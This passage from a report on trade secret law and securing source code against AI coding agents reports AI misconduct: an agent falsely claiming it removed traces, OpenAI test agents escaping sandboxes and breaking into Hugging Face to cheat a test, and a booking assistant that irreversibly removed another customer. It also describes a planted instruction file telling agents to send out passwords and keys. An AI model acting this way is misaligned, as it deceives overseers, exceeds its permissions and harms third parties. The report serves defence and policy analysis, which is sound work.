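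WeRide's expert believed it was impossible to develop these abilities independently in that time. The new employer also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, as WeRide's code required. Shortly before leaving WeRide, Huang had copied 1,192 files from one work laptop to a USB device and erased the hard drive of another. Davila ordered Huang and the affiliated companies AllRide and ZZX not to use WeRide's confidential information while the case continued. He refused to issue an order against WeRide's former chief executive because WeRide hadn't shown a sufficient connection between the executive and those companies.

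The court based this order on WeRide's chances of winning and never held a trial on the question of use. Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020) reports that Davila later granted a default against the defendants because they had corrupted source code and destroyed emails.

Coding agents have weakened the argument that fast development is evidence of copying. In 2018, ten weeks was too short to develop WeRide's features honestly, but a small team with agents can now build many products in that time. An expert would have to estimate how long the work takes with the agents the competitor used, and that estimate could be out of date before the trial.

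Shared mistakes may be better evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites a 2015 decision that let the software company Autodesk continue its case against ZWCAD because the two companies' products allegedly had identical oddities and bugs. The law firm also suggests looking for patent applications that overlap with the secret, or for a product that the competitor previously could not make.

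An agent that rewrites a program would change the names and structure but might keep the original's oddities. If a shop's program gives extra scrutiny to orders above $83.50, a threshold its engineers found by trial and error, the same threshold in a competitor's program would be hard to explain as coincidence. Someone who knew this could tell the agent to change the threshold, but hundreds of such changes could make the program work worse.

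To find such details, the shop would usually need to see the competitor's code. Davila let WeRide and its rivals examine each other's source code early in the case, but a court normally allows this only if the complaint already makes a plausible claim. xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI failed at that stage. In February 2026, the judge found that xAI had described what its former employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did with any secrets. She dismissed the revised complaint in June, holding that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

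xAI's earlier success against one of these employees, Xuechen Li, also hurt its case against OpenAI. It had obtained a court order that temporarily kept him from working there, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Because he never started, the court had no basis to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took. An employer that acts quickly enough to prevent harm may therefore have less evidence against the competitor.

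Use is even harder to prove if a competitor trains a model on stolen code. Beck Reed Riden points out that even a model's developers can't fully trace its abilities to particular training material.

### What AI logs can add

An AI platform's logs may record the rebuilding. If the invoice developer used the shop's AI account, the account's log could contain the code she supplied, her request to make the result look different, and the program the agent wrote. These records would connect the two programs even if they shared no text, and her request could be strong evidence that she acted deliberately.

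A careful employee might spread the work over many sessions. Quinn Emanuel describes someone who asks about one component at a time and combines the answers later. Each question might look like ordinary work, so an expert would have to judge whether the whole series reproduced the secret.

The provider may hold these records, and the employee may be able to delete them. Quinn Emanuel advises employers to review logs before the employee learns of the investigation and, if necessary, to seek an emergency court order to preserve them. The firm considers the logs hard to fabricate. But they are better evidence of what the employee asked than of what the agent did, since Float's agent reported removing traces it hadn't removed.

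The shop's log also can't show what the competitor did with the program. There may be no log at all if the developer used a personal account or ran an open-weight model at home. Hetzscholdt's report cites a Verizon finding that 67% of employees reach AI services through accounts their company doesn't control.

### Summaries taken to a new job

Suppose instead that the developer leaves with a ten-page summary of the fraud detection system that an agent wrote for her. The act covers information however it is stored, so the summary can contain a trade secret even if it quotes no code. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, even facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, though the personal skills and abilities that employees develop at work are excluded.

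A summary may mix trade secrets with general knowledge. Its explanation of how the shop weighs different warning signs could be a trade secret, but its explanation of the textbook statistics behind that method would not be. If the developer studied the summary and took only what she remembered, the shop would have to separate the secrets from the general knowledge without a document to compare. No court seems to have decided how much of an agent's explanation becomes part of an employee's own skill.

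A summary of the whole product might also be a secret even if many of the facts in it aren't. The best precedent is the trade secret ruling in the Compulife dispute, which Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses. Compulife let anyone request insurance quotes on its website, and its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. The appeals court ruled in 2020 that a single quote wasn't secret but the collection could be. It also held that using a bot to gather more data than a person feasibly could may be improper, even if the website is public.

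Compulife later won its trade secret claim, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2024. The court acknowledged that automated collection is often legitimate. These competitors had also copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work, so the decision doesn't make every large automated search improper.

An employer could use the same reasoning against an employee whose agent read the whole codebase, arguing that permission to open any file for work never included permission to analyse them all at once. The employer usually wouldn't need this argument if the employee had given a summary to a competitor, because that already breaches her duty of confidentiality. The argument would matter most if she had collected the information but hadn't yet used or shared it. Courts haven't settled whether Compulife applies to someone with a valid account, and a clear written rule about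 agents would give the employer a firmer basis for a claim.

Just keeping the summary may not be enough for a claim. Under California law, an employee who has a trade secret but didn't wrongfully acquire, disclose or use it hasn't misappropriated it, though they may have breached their contract. An employee could also take such material without asking for a summary, by exporting their conversation history to another account, which Quinn Emanuel notes many AI platforms allow.

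### Showing reasonable measures after staff use outside AI tools

A company can also weaken its own claim by letting staff put code into outside AI tools. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. She accused OpenAI of taking "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in ChatGPT. The court held that they weren't secret because she had shared them with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the court found that ownership didn't make the output secret.

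Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) concludes from the case that using an AI tool to create something valuable can undermine its protection. This is a fair warning to people who accept a provider's standard consumer terms, but it applies less clearly when a contract requires the provider to keep a company's code confidential. The court relied on a rule about disclosure to people with no duty of confidentiality, so such a contract should help.

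The decision also leaves open what happens when an employee pastes code into a personal account against the company's rules. Trinidad chose to share her own ideas, whereas this employee would be sharing the company's code without permission. The 2024 Compulife decision gives careful companies some support. The court found Compulife's precautions reasonable as a whole, even though one licensee hadn't signed a licence until long after the taking and one defendant had gained access with a misleading email.

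A company that knows staff are pasting code into unapproved tools and does nothing would have a weaker case. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says that courts increasingly look at whether a company treated AI tools as a specific risk. It suggests checking providers' practices, telling staff what they may submit, restricting the use of company data for training and keeping the most sensitive information out of such tools. The trend is less established than the firm implies. Its three examples are Samsung's leaks, a lawsuit over a salesperson's AI transcription tool, and Trinidad. The firm doesn't describe the Samsung leaks as a court case, and neither of the other two, as it describes them, is a ruling that a company lost trade secret protection because of what an employee typed.

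A provider's assurance that its models don't store data may also offer less protection than it seems to. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers gave three models extra training in turning plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that weren't part of the extra training. Published books probably appear many times in a model's original training data, so a model is less likely to reproduce code that one employee pasted once. A provider's promise not to train on the code would protect the company better than an assurance about what its models store.

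### Damages, court orders and deletion

A successful owner can recover its losses, plus any gain the defendant made that those losses don't cover. Alternatively, the court can order the defendant to pay a reasonable fee for the unauthorised use. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice the damages on top. A theft that cost the owner $1 million could lead to an award of $3 million, plus legal fees. In Compulife, the trial court awarded about $184,000 in compensation and twice that as punishment.

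Appeals courts may overturn large awards. In 2026 an appeals court threw out the medical device maker Insulet's victory in an insulin pump case, according to Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Within days, the same court gave a software company another chance at larger damages from Ford.

The owner normally has three years to sue from when it discovers the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. This helps an owner when a competitor has used its secret undetected for years.

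Money can't make leaked information secret again, so owners often also ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the defendant to stop using the secret or take steps to protect it. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can have federal officers seize material without warning the defendant, who might otherwise hide or destroy it. Courts can also order people to return or delete confidential files.

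Deleting an AI model is a more drastic remedy. Quinn Emanuel says the US Federal Trade Commission has required it in privacy cases and *The New York Times* has asked for it in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The trade secret act lets courts order steps to protect a secret, which could arguably include deleting a model, but courts haven't settled when this would be justified. Machine unlearning, a milder alternative, is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model. Tests can often still detect traces of that data, and imperfect removal may even help someone work out what the data was.

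Deleting a model makes sense only if someone trained it on the secret. An agent that reads the shop's code to rebuild a program doesn't normally change the model it runs on. In that case, a court could order the developer and the competitor to delete the rebuilt program, the summaries and the saved conversations, but not the model.

### Limits on the employer

The federal act also protects people who change jobs. An injunction can't prevent someone from taking a job. A court can place conditions on the new job, but they must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret and "not merely on the information the person knows", such as what they learned from years of working with the code. An AI-written summary of that code saved the night before a resignation could be evidence of such a threat.

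Some American states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects this argument because it would work like a noncompete agreement, which California law generally forbids. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that tighter limits on noncompetes may lead employers to bring more trade secret claims. An employer that brings a claim in bad faith may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

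The act separately protects whistleblowers. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Employees can also include secrets in a court filing under seal, which the public can't read. Suppose an agent helps the shop's developer discover that the fraud detection illegally singles out customers by religion. She could take the relevant code to a regulator, but the act wouldn't protect her if she posted it online. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into systems to get the evidence.

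Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer can't recover the extra damages or legal fees from a person who never received this notice.

The act has no provision for an employee who asks an outside AI service whether the code is illegal before contacting a lawyer. An AI service is neither a lawyer nor a government official, so she could lose the immunity for that disclosure even if she later reported the code properly.

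## Limiting and monitoring access to code

A company can sue only after someone has taken its code, and it must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the code secret. Those measures also protect the code directly, because an agent can explain only the files it can open. Most of these measures are older than AI agents and need adjusting now that employees can use agents to understand nearly everything they have permission to read.

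### Who can read which repositories

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for its task. In the online shop example, the invoice developer could read the invoice code and the shared code it depends on, but not the fraud team's repository. If her program needs to know whether an order looks fraudulent, it can send the order to a service that the fraud team runs and get back a yes or no, so nobody on the invoice team has to see how the service decides.

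Limiting which repositories developers can read also limits how many stray credentials they can access. At the rate GitGuardian found in internal repositories, a developer who can read all 200 of a company's repositories can access credentials in about 64 of them, while one who can read 12 can access them in about four.

Anyone who can copy a Git repository normally gets every file in it, so a company that keeps all its products in one repository has to split it before it can limit who reads each product's code. Access requests also take staff time. If 1,000 developers each make two requests a month and each request takes half an hour, the total is 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time jobs. The company could approve most requests automatically, let the access expire after a few weeks, and have people review only requests for its most valuable code.

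No public study appears to compare companies that restrict read access to code with those that don't, so the case for least privilege is based on reasoning and individual thefts. Many companies haven't applied it to agents. TechRepublic's *The AI Agent Security Gap Australia Enterprises Are Skipping* reports that most deployments give agents broad, developer-level access by default, without the review a new employee with the same access would get.

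### Old permissions and new assistants

Forgotten permissions matter more once an AI assistant searches everything an employee can read, so the company should remove them before connecting the assistant.

An audit can compare the list of people with read access to each repository against records of who opened it in the past six months. The company then removes unused access unless the repository's owner gives a reason to keep it. The audit should check groups that include the whole staff first, because one careless grant to such a group exposes a repository to everyone.

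The auditor also has to test the assistant. If the assistant searches with its own account, which can read everything, it must check the permissions of the person asking before it answers. Otherwise it could explain the fraud team's code to the invoice developer, who doesn't have access to that code.

Some rarely used permissions are necessary. An engineer may open the payment code only once a year, to fix an overnight failure that stops customers from paying. For these cases, companies can provide emergency access that works immediately and notifies the code's owner.

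Monitoring only the repositories would miss agents that employees build in other software. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research by the security company Nudge Security into agents built in customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on employees' credentials and bypass the usual controls on devices and accounts. A project tracker may hold design notes and lists of unfixed flaws, which can be as sensitive as the code.

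### What data loss prevention misses

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for confidential data leaving an organisation and blocks or reports it. A typical product monitors email, uploads and USB drives. It searches them for labels and telltale phrases, or compares outgoing files with fingerprints of confidential ones. If a developer uploads the fraud team's main source file to private storage, the software can match the upload to the original.

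An agent's one-page explanation of the same file shares few words with it, so the fingerprint doesn't match. The explanation may also appear only as an answer on the developer's screen, leaving no file to inspect. To catch it, the software would have to recognise that the explanation describes a confidential method and that the reader has no work-related reason to see it. A language model could attempt this, but developers routinely ask for such explanations, so most of the alarms would be about legitimate work.

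Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) similarly describes most companies' security tools as built for a world where "data stayed in recognizable forms". This description is the report's own commentary, not a result of its survey of 1,253 security professionals. Netskope, which distributes the report, sells security software.

DLP software still works against carelessness and simple copying. Verizon's data on source code sent to outside AI services came from such software, so it evidently detects a good deal of pasted code. To protect methods as well as files, a company has to monitor agents as they read the code, when it can record exactly which files they open.

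### Recording prompts and actions

A useful log records who started the agent, what they asked, which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it produced. Czarniak adds that when an agent changes code, the log should identify the model version, the test results and the engineer who approved the change, and that nobody should be able to alter this record afterwards.

The software around the model should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work can be false, as it was at Float.

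Many companies don't have such records. Research by Palo Alto Networks, which sells monitoring products, found that 40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions (Pogorelec, 2026). Australian companies face little official pressure to do better. According to TechRepublic, none of the frameworks that apply to them requires proof that a company can see what an agent did at the moment it acted.

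Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping a complete log of agent activity. If 1,000 developers' agents each handled 10 million tokens a day, the log would grow by only about 35 gigabytes a day. Protecting the log is harder because it will contain copies of the confidential code and any passwords the agents read, so it needs tighter access controls than the repositories themselves.

### Reviewing patterns over time

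A single question about unfamiliar code is weak evidence of misuse, but fifty in a month about a product the employee doesn't work on are stronger evidence, especially if they cover its components one after another. Reviewers can compare each employee with their own past behavior and with colleagues in the same job.

This also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, software that checked every request separately produced 100 false alarms a week, or about 5,200 a year. If the company instead reviewed each of its 1,000 developers once a month and wrongly flagged 2% of them each time, it would get 240 false alarms a year, each with a month of context. If two developers were stealing code that year and the review caught one, security staff would have examined about 240 innocent records to find one thief. Reviewers should therefore begin by asking the employee's manager about current projects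 rather than accusing anyone.

Normal behavior is harder to establish for agents than for people. An agent may read ten files for one task and 3,000 for the next, and a new version of its model may work differently. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reports that 46% of security professionals told the security firm Abnormal AI that they couldn't set safe baselines for agents' activity. Among companies investing in software that monitors behavior, more than four in ten are directing it at agents, a far larger share than for any other technology. Abnormal AI sells such software, so it benefits from reporting both the difficulty and the demand.

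### What 600 security chiefs reported

In Trellix's survey of 600 heads of security, 95% said an AI agent or other autonomous system had been "linked to" an insider incident at their company in the past 12 months. That wording could cover both an agent that caused a theft and one that someone happened to use during a theft. Pogorelec points out that the 95% doesn't show how many incidents were serious. All but 13 of the 600 companies reported an insider incident, which suggests respondents counted many minor ones.

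Of the respondents, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Just over half had no insider-risk strategy in operation.

Respondents estimated that detecting an incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. In DTEX's simulations, an agent needed at most 30 minutes to gather and transfer files, so it would have finished long before anyone noticed. Real detection times are probably longer than respondents estimated, because their estimates can't account for incidents they never discovered. The copying that xAI and Float reported went unnoticed for weeks or months.

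### When someone leaves

Removing a departing employee's access only prevents further copying, and xAI, WeRide and Float complained of copying that happened before access was removed. When an employee gives notice, the company should therefore also review their recent activity, including what they asked agents to do.

Agents make it harder to remove an employee's access. An employee may have set up agents that run on a schedule, as the automatic copying in the Float case did, and closing the employee's account doesn't necessarily stop an agent that has its own access token. The company needs a list of the agents each person created and the credentials those agents hold.

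Companies often lack such lists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes agents that run on shared credentials, inherited permissions or their creator's access, so that over time nobody is sure who is responsible for them. Companies may also hesitate to shut down an agent that other staff rely on. If they name a second owner when the agent is created, they don't have to choose between shutting it down and leaving it running without an owner.

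### Text that misleads an agent

The controls described so far are designed for agents that do what their users want. Agents need further controls because other people can mislead them through the code they read. A repository may contain comments addressed to agents, as well as files that agents are meant to obey, such as instructions for testing the project. An attacker who can change one of these instruction files can influence every agent that works in the repository.

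*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes real files that Google's malware-scanning service received. One instruction file told agents to send passwords and keys to an outside address without telling the user. It had circulated for nearly two months without any security product detecting it, because it was written in plain English and the scanners look for malicious code. Settings files can also send an employee's prompts and source code through an unknown company's servers while the agent appears to work normally.

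Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies define which files of this kind a repository may contain and review every change to them. This takes little work, since most repositories have only a few. They also promote Google's own product for judging what such files are for. Neither measure covers ordinary comments or borrowed components, which are too numerous for people to check.

McDaniel therefore argues that companies should contain an agent rather than rely on telling it what to do. He recommends sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and hooks, conventional programs that check each of the agent's actions against fixed rules. A hook that blocks every connection to an unapproved address will do so however persuasive the planted text is. McDaniel calls sandboxes and hooks "the boundaries that hold", but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that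 they don't always hold.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the agents did this to cheat on a test of hacking skills.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but that agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. From May onwards, agents used that service as a message board and reached the internet through flaws in it. Their activity caused an outage in early July, after which OpenAI rebuilt the service. By 8 July, the day the rebuild ended, agents had found new ways through.

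Two days later, an agent collected Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally made public. The agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took some private data and more credentials, including some for code repositories. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the agents' discovery, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

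The agents persisted partly because some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. A company can likewise accept "I couldn't do this" as a result from its own agents.

OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

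More alerts might not have been enough either. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

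An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to do this. The agents at OpenAI had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, and the company later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and harness could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Milder cases happen with everyday tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an assistant that was supposed to book a gym class. It changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

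### Mandiant's controls for agents

Czarniak's guidance for Mandiant on controlling agents that search a company's code recommends running each agent in an isolated container without special privileges, so that a misled agent can damage only what is inside. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that such isolation tends to fail at the services the container can reach. An agent that builds software needs a service to supply packages, and flaws in that service can let the agent out of the container. The company therefore has to secure and monitor every service the container can reach, as well as the container itself.

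Each agent also gets its own machine identity, an account separate from any employee's but linked to a person who is responsible for it. If the invoice developer's agent used her account, the shop couldn't tell from its records which files she opened and which the agent opened. A separate account lets the shop track the agent's activity and give it less access than she has.

The agent logs in with a short-lived token that works only for the repository and branch under review, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't use the token to alter the company's other products. A branch is a separate line of changes within a repository. On most hosting services, permission to read a repository covers all its branches, so it is the repository limit that protects confidential methods. The branch limit mainly restricts what the agent can change.

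Mandiant also advises companies to get a zero data retention agreement, under which the model's provider keeps neither the code nor the model's answers. Czarniak wants to ensure that providers never train models on a company's code or on the flaws an agent finds there. The company has to trust the provider to comply. It must also keep its own records, because the provider will have none to hand over if the company later needs evidence of a theft.

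Finally, the company monitors where data flows while the agent runs, to stop confidential material from reaching unapproved services. Czarniak concedes that tracing data through a language model is still difficult. Once the agent has read a file, anything it writes could paraphrase part of that file. DLP software has the same problem with summaries. A cruder rule that is easier to enforce is to block an agent that has opened confidential code from connecting to any outside address except the model provider's.

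Czarniak doesn't measure how much these controls reduce the risk. The controls suit a security team's scanning agents best, because the team decides where those run. Developers' own assistants usually run on laptops, where the developer's files and accounts are easy to access.

### The cost to useful work

*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security chiefs want to restrict agents that have too much access without losing the benefit of using them. Limiting access does reduce that benefit. The agents that Li and colleagues tested already missed flaws by not following calls far enough. An agent limited to one repository can't follow a call into another, so it will miss more flaws and write code that duplicates what another team already has.

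Strict limits can also push employees towards tools the company can't monitor. If the approved assistant can't answer a question, a developer with a deadline may paste the code into a personal AI account, leaving the company with no record of what was shared and no agreement with the provider.

Companies can ease both problems by basing each agent's access on its job. An agent that searches for flaws could read every repository if it runs in isolation and reports only to the security team. A developer's everyday assistant could read only shared code and the code in that developer's own area. The security agent's reports would need strict protection because they would describe weaknesses in every product.

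### The cost to staff privacy

Logging prompts is surveillance of employees, even if the purpose is to monitor agents. People ask assistants about their health, their pay and whether to resign. The shop's developer might ask whether the fraud detection illegally singles out customers by religion, and a manager who read the log would learn of her concern before she had spoken to a regulator. Among Trellix's respondents, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detection, more than named any other barrier. In Germany, elected staff representatives have a say in whether a company may introduce such monitoring.

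A company can make monitoring less intrusive by telling staff what it records and by keeping the list of files an agent opened separate from the text of the prompts. The file list reveals little about the employee and would show most of the unusual searches. The prompts are far more personal, so the company could keep them sealed until two people, one of them from outside the security team, agree there is a reason to read them.

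Deleting prompts quickly protects staff further but can destroy evidence. Float's officer asked for the copying on 14 January, and the founders began to suspect him on 14 April, 90 days later. A 90-day limit would have erased the request at about the time they started looking. Keeping access records for several years and prompts for one would have preserved the evidence, but it would also have meant holding a year of every developer's questions.

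## Finding and fixing flaws before attackers do

Besides limiting who can read its code, a company can run agents on that code to find flaws and try to repair them before anyone exploits them. Limiting access leaves the flaws in place, where employees who still need access, or a thief who gets a copy, could find them. The company has the source code, the engineers who wrote it and the right to change it, and few attackers have all three.

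### Okta's search of its own code

Okta's software manages logins for other companies, so a serious flaw in it could let attackers into many organisations at once. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels) describes how Okta spent several months looking for such flaws with two restricted models, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber Preview and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The search covered millions of lines of code in hundreds of repositories. Okta began with the programs that customers install on their own machines, which are also the easiest for an attacker to get a copy of.

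Okta wrote its own harness and ran four pipelines in it. One runs eight steps in sequence and returns up to three times to code that earlier passes didn't cover. Another starts with two scanners running in parallel and later splits the findings into four batches for rechecking. Each step runs as a separate Codex or Claude Code session and receives only selected files from the previous step, which keeps irrelevant material out of the model's context window.

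Okta's use of four pipelines and two models produced duplicate findings and more triage work, which it accepted because it wanted to learn which steps work. It concluded that different sequences of steps tend to find different types of flaw. This fits the earlier evidence that the findings from separate searches of the same code overlap only partly.

Okta also recorded the session at every step. If an agent did something interesting mid-search, an expert could reload that step and direct the model from there. Reviewers could check what an agent had done instead of relying on its final report.

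Some agents searched alone, while others worked with engineers who knew the code and steered them towards risky areas, such as complicated login procedures and encryption. Often an agent's report was wrong as described, but an engineer who followed it up found a real vulnerability. Guillardoy and Nickels report that the best results came from experts and agents working together.

They don't say how many flaws Okta found or what share of the findings were false, so it's unclear how much the engineers added. The engineers contributed partly by choosing where to look. An agent working alone from the same starting points might have done nearly as well, but someone would still have had to know where to start.

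The models regularly overstated how serious their findings were. For example, a model might treat code as directly reachable from the internet when Okta hadn't set it up that way. The maintainers who rated Anthropic's findings saw the same tendency. It's hard to avoid when a model has only the source code and no information about how the company runs the program. Okta's engineers needed many weeks to check, reproduce and report the flaws.

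### Rubrik's new process and the rise in spending

Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery software, had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. The model flagged so many potential problems that the company rebuilt its review process instead of adding reviewers, according to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026). Rubrik's team built a harness that gives the model information about the business and its security. The first pass covered entire repositories, and later passes focused on patterns found in the first.

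Rubrik says this cut the raw findings to a much shorter list of priorities, but it hasn't published numbers. It also decided not to automate every repair. For critical problems, it would rather have automation it can trust than automate as much as possible.

Other companies are spending more on security, in what The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* describes as a "spending spree." 董's *企业修漏洞速度赶不上AI找漏洞，银行、能源巨头掀起网络安全支出潮* relays the article's details. Bank of America was recruiting 1,000 contractors to fix flaws in its software using AI tools. A large American energy supplier had raised its security budget by more than 10%, to about $30 million, and was already drawing on next year's budget. At the IT services company Diversified, most of about 100 IT staff had to stop their usual work to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and in the software library Brotli.

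Surveys show a smaller change. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI has become the main reason for new security spending, but that overall growth is fairly modest. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) makes the same point in its title. These surveys are compatible with accounts of a larger change if a few large companies are spending much more while most pay for AI tools by cutting other spending. Both survey reports also date from September, before the PHP flaws became public in October.

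More searching doesn't always cost more. The software company UiPath recently cut its spending on models like Mythos by switching to cheaper open-source ones.

### How many flaws get fixed

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on what happens after an agent finds a flaw, though they cover only open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that "disclosed" means someone has reported the flaw to the project's maintainers, not that the flaw is public. The table compares Coopersmith's record of the May figures with Anthropic's latest figures (2026).

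| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This estimate is rough because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some of those flaws may not need a patch.

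Maintainers had patched a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws. As of May, they had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 that Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity.

Many more findings haven't reached maintainers. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

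VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. It was 421 when Garrity examined the data in September and has since risen by 208, while VulnCheck's count rose by 15 over roughly the same period.

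KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes the fix rate to checking every finding before reporting it and including proof. The small scale probably helped too, since each project received only eight reports on average.

### Why repairs take so long

By convention, researchers keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days while the software's maintainers prepare a patch. In May, Anthropic said that many of its reports were still within this period, and that it might have missed patches released without an announcement.

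By November, the 90 days explain much less of the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later. The true share could be a little higher, because Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports and discounted duplicates.

A larger reason is that maintainers have too much to do. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

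Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. He says the repair is usually quick once the project has confirmed a flaw.

In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that sign up. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

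The scanner was therefore right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% of the time if all real problems count. The 91% is close to the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's security firms confirm, a rate that includes flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers still have to spend time reading and assessing accurate reports of trivial problems. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg wrote.

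Companies can usually fix their own code faster than volunteers can. Customers of Anthropic's scanner Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing code they owned instead of going through volunteer maintainers.

But large companies have fallen behind too. ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting at which a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up with Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

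A patch also protects nobody until customers install it. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, according to Carrier Management (2026). Installing such an update without testing it may break something else. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies within about a week in November. These outages suggest that hurried patching is causing failures.

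Agents can write patches as well as find flaws, but Czarniak recommends that they only propose changes, not add them to the product. An automatic system should then run the original exploit against the patched program, along with the usual tests, to check that the exploit fails and everything else still works. An engineer should review the result, and the company should be able to restore the previous version quickly. This process reduces the work of writing patches more than the work of checking them, which causes most of the delay.

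Money may help with that, and Anthropic has put $35 million of credits for its models into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). But the credits pay for more work by AI models, and the scarcest resource so far has been maintainers' time.

### Deciding what to fix first

A company that can't repair everything at once needs an order of priority. Czarniak suggests scoring each flaw from 0 to 100:

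priority = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat

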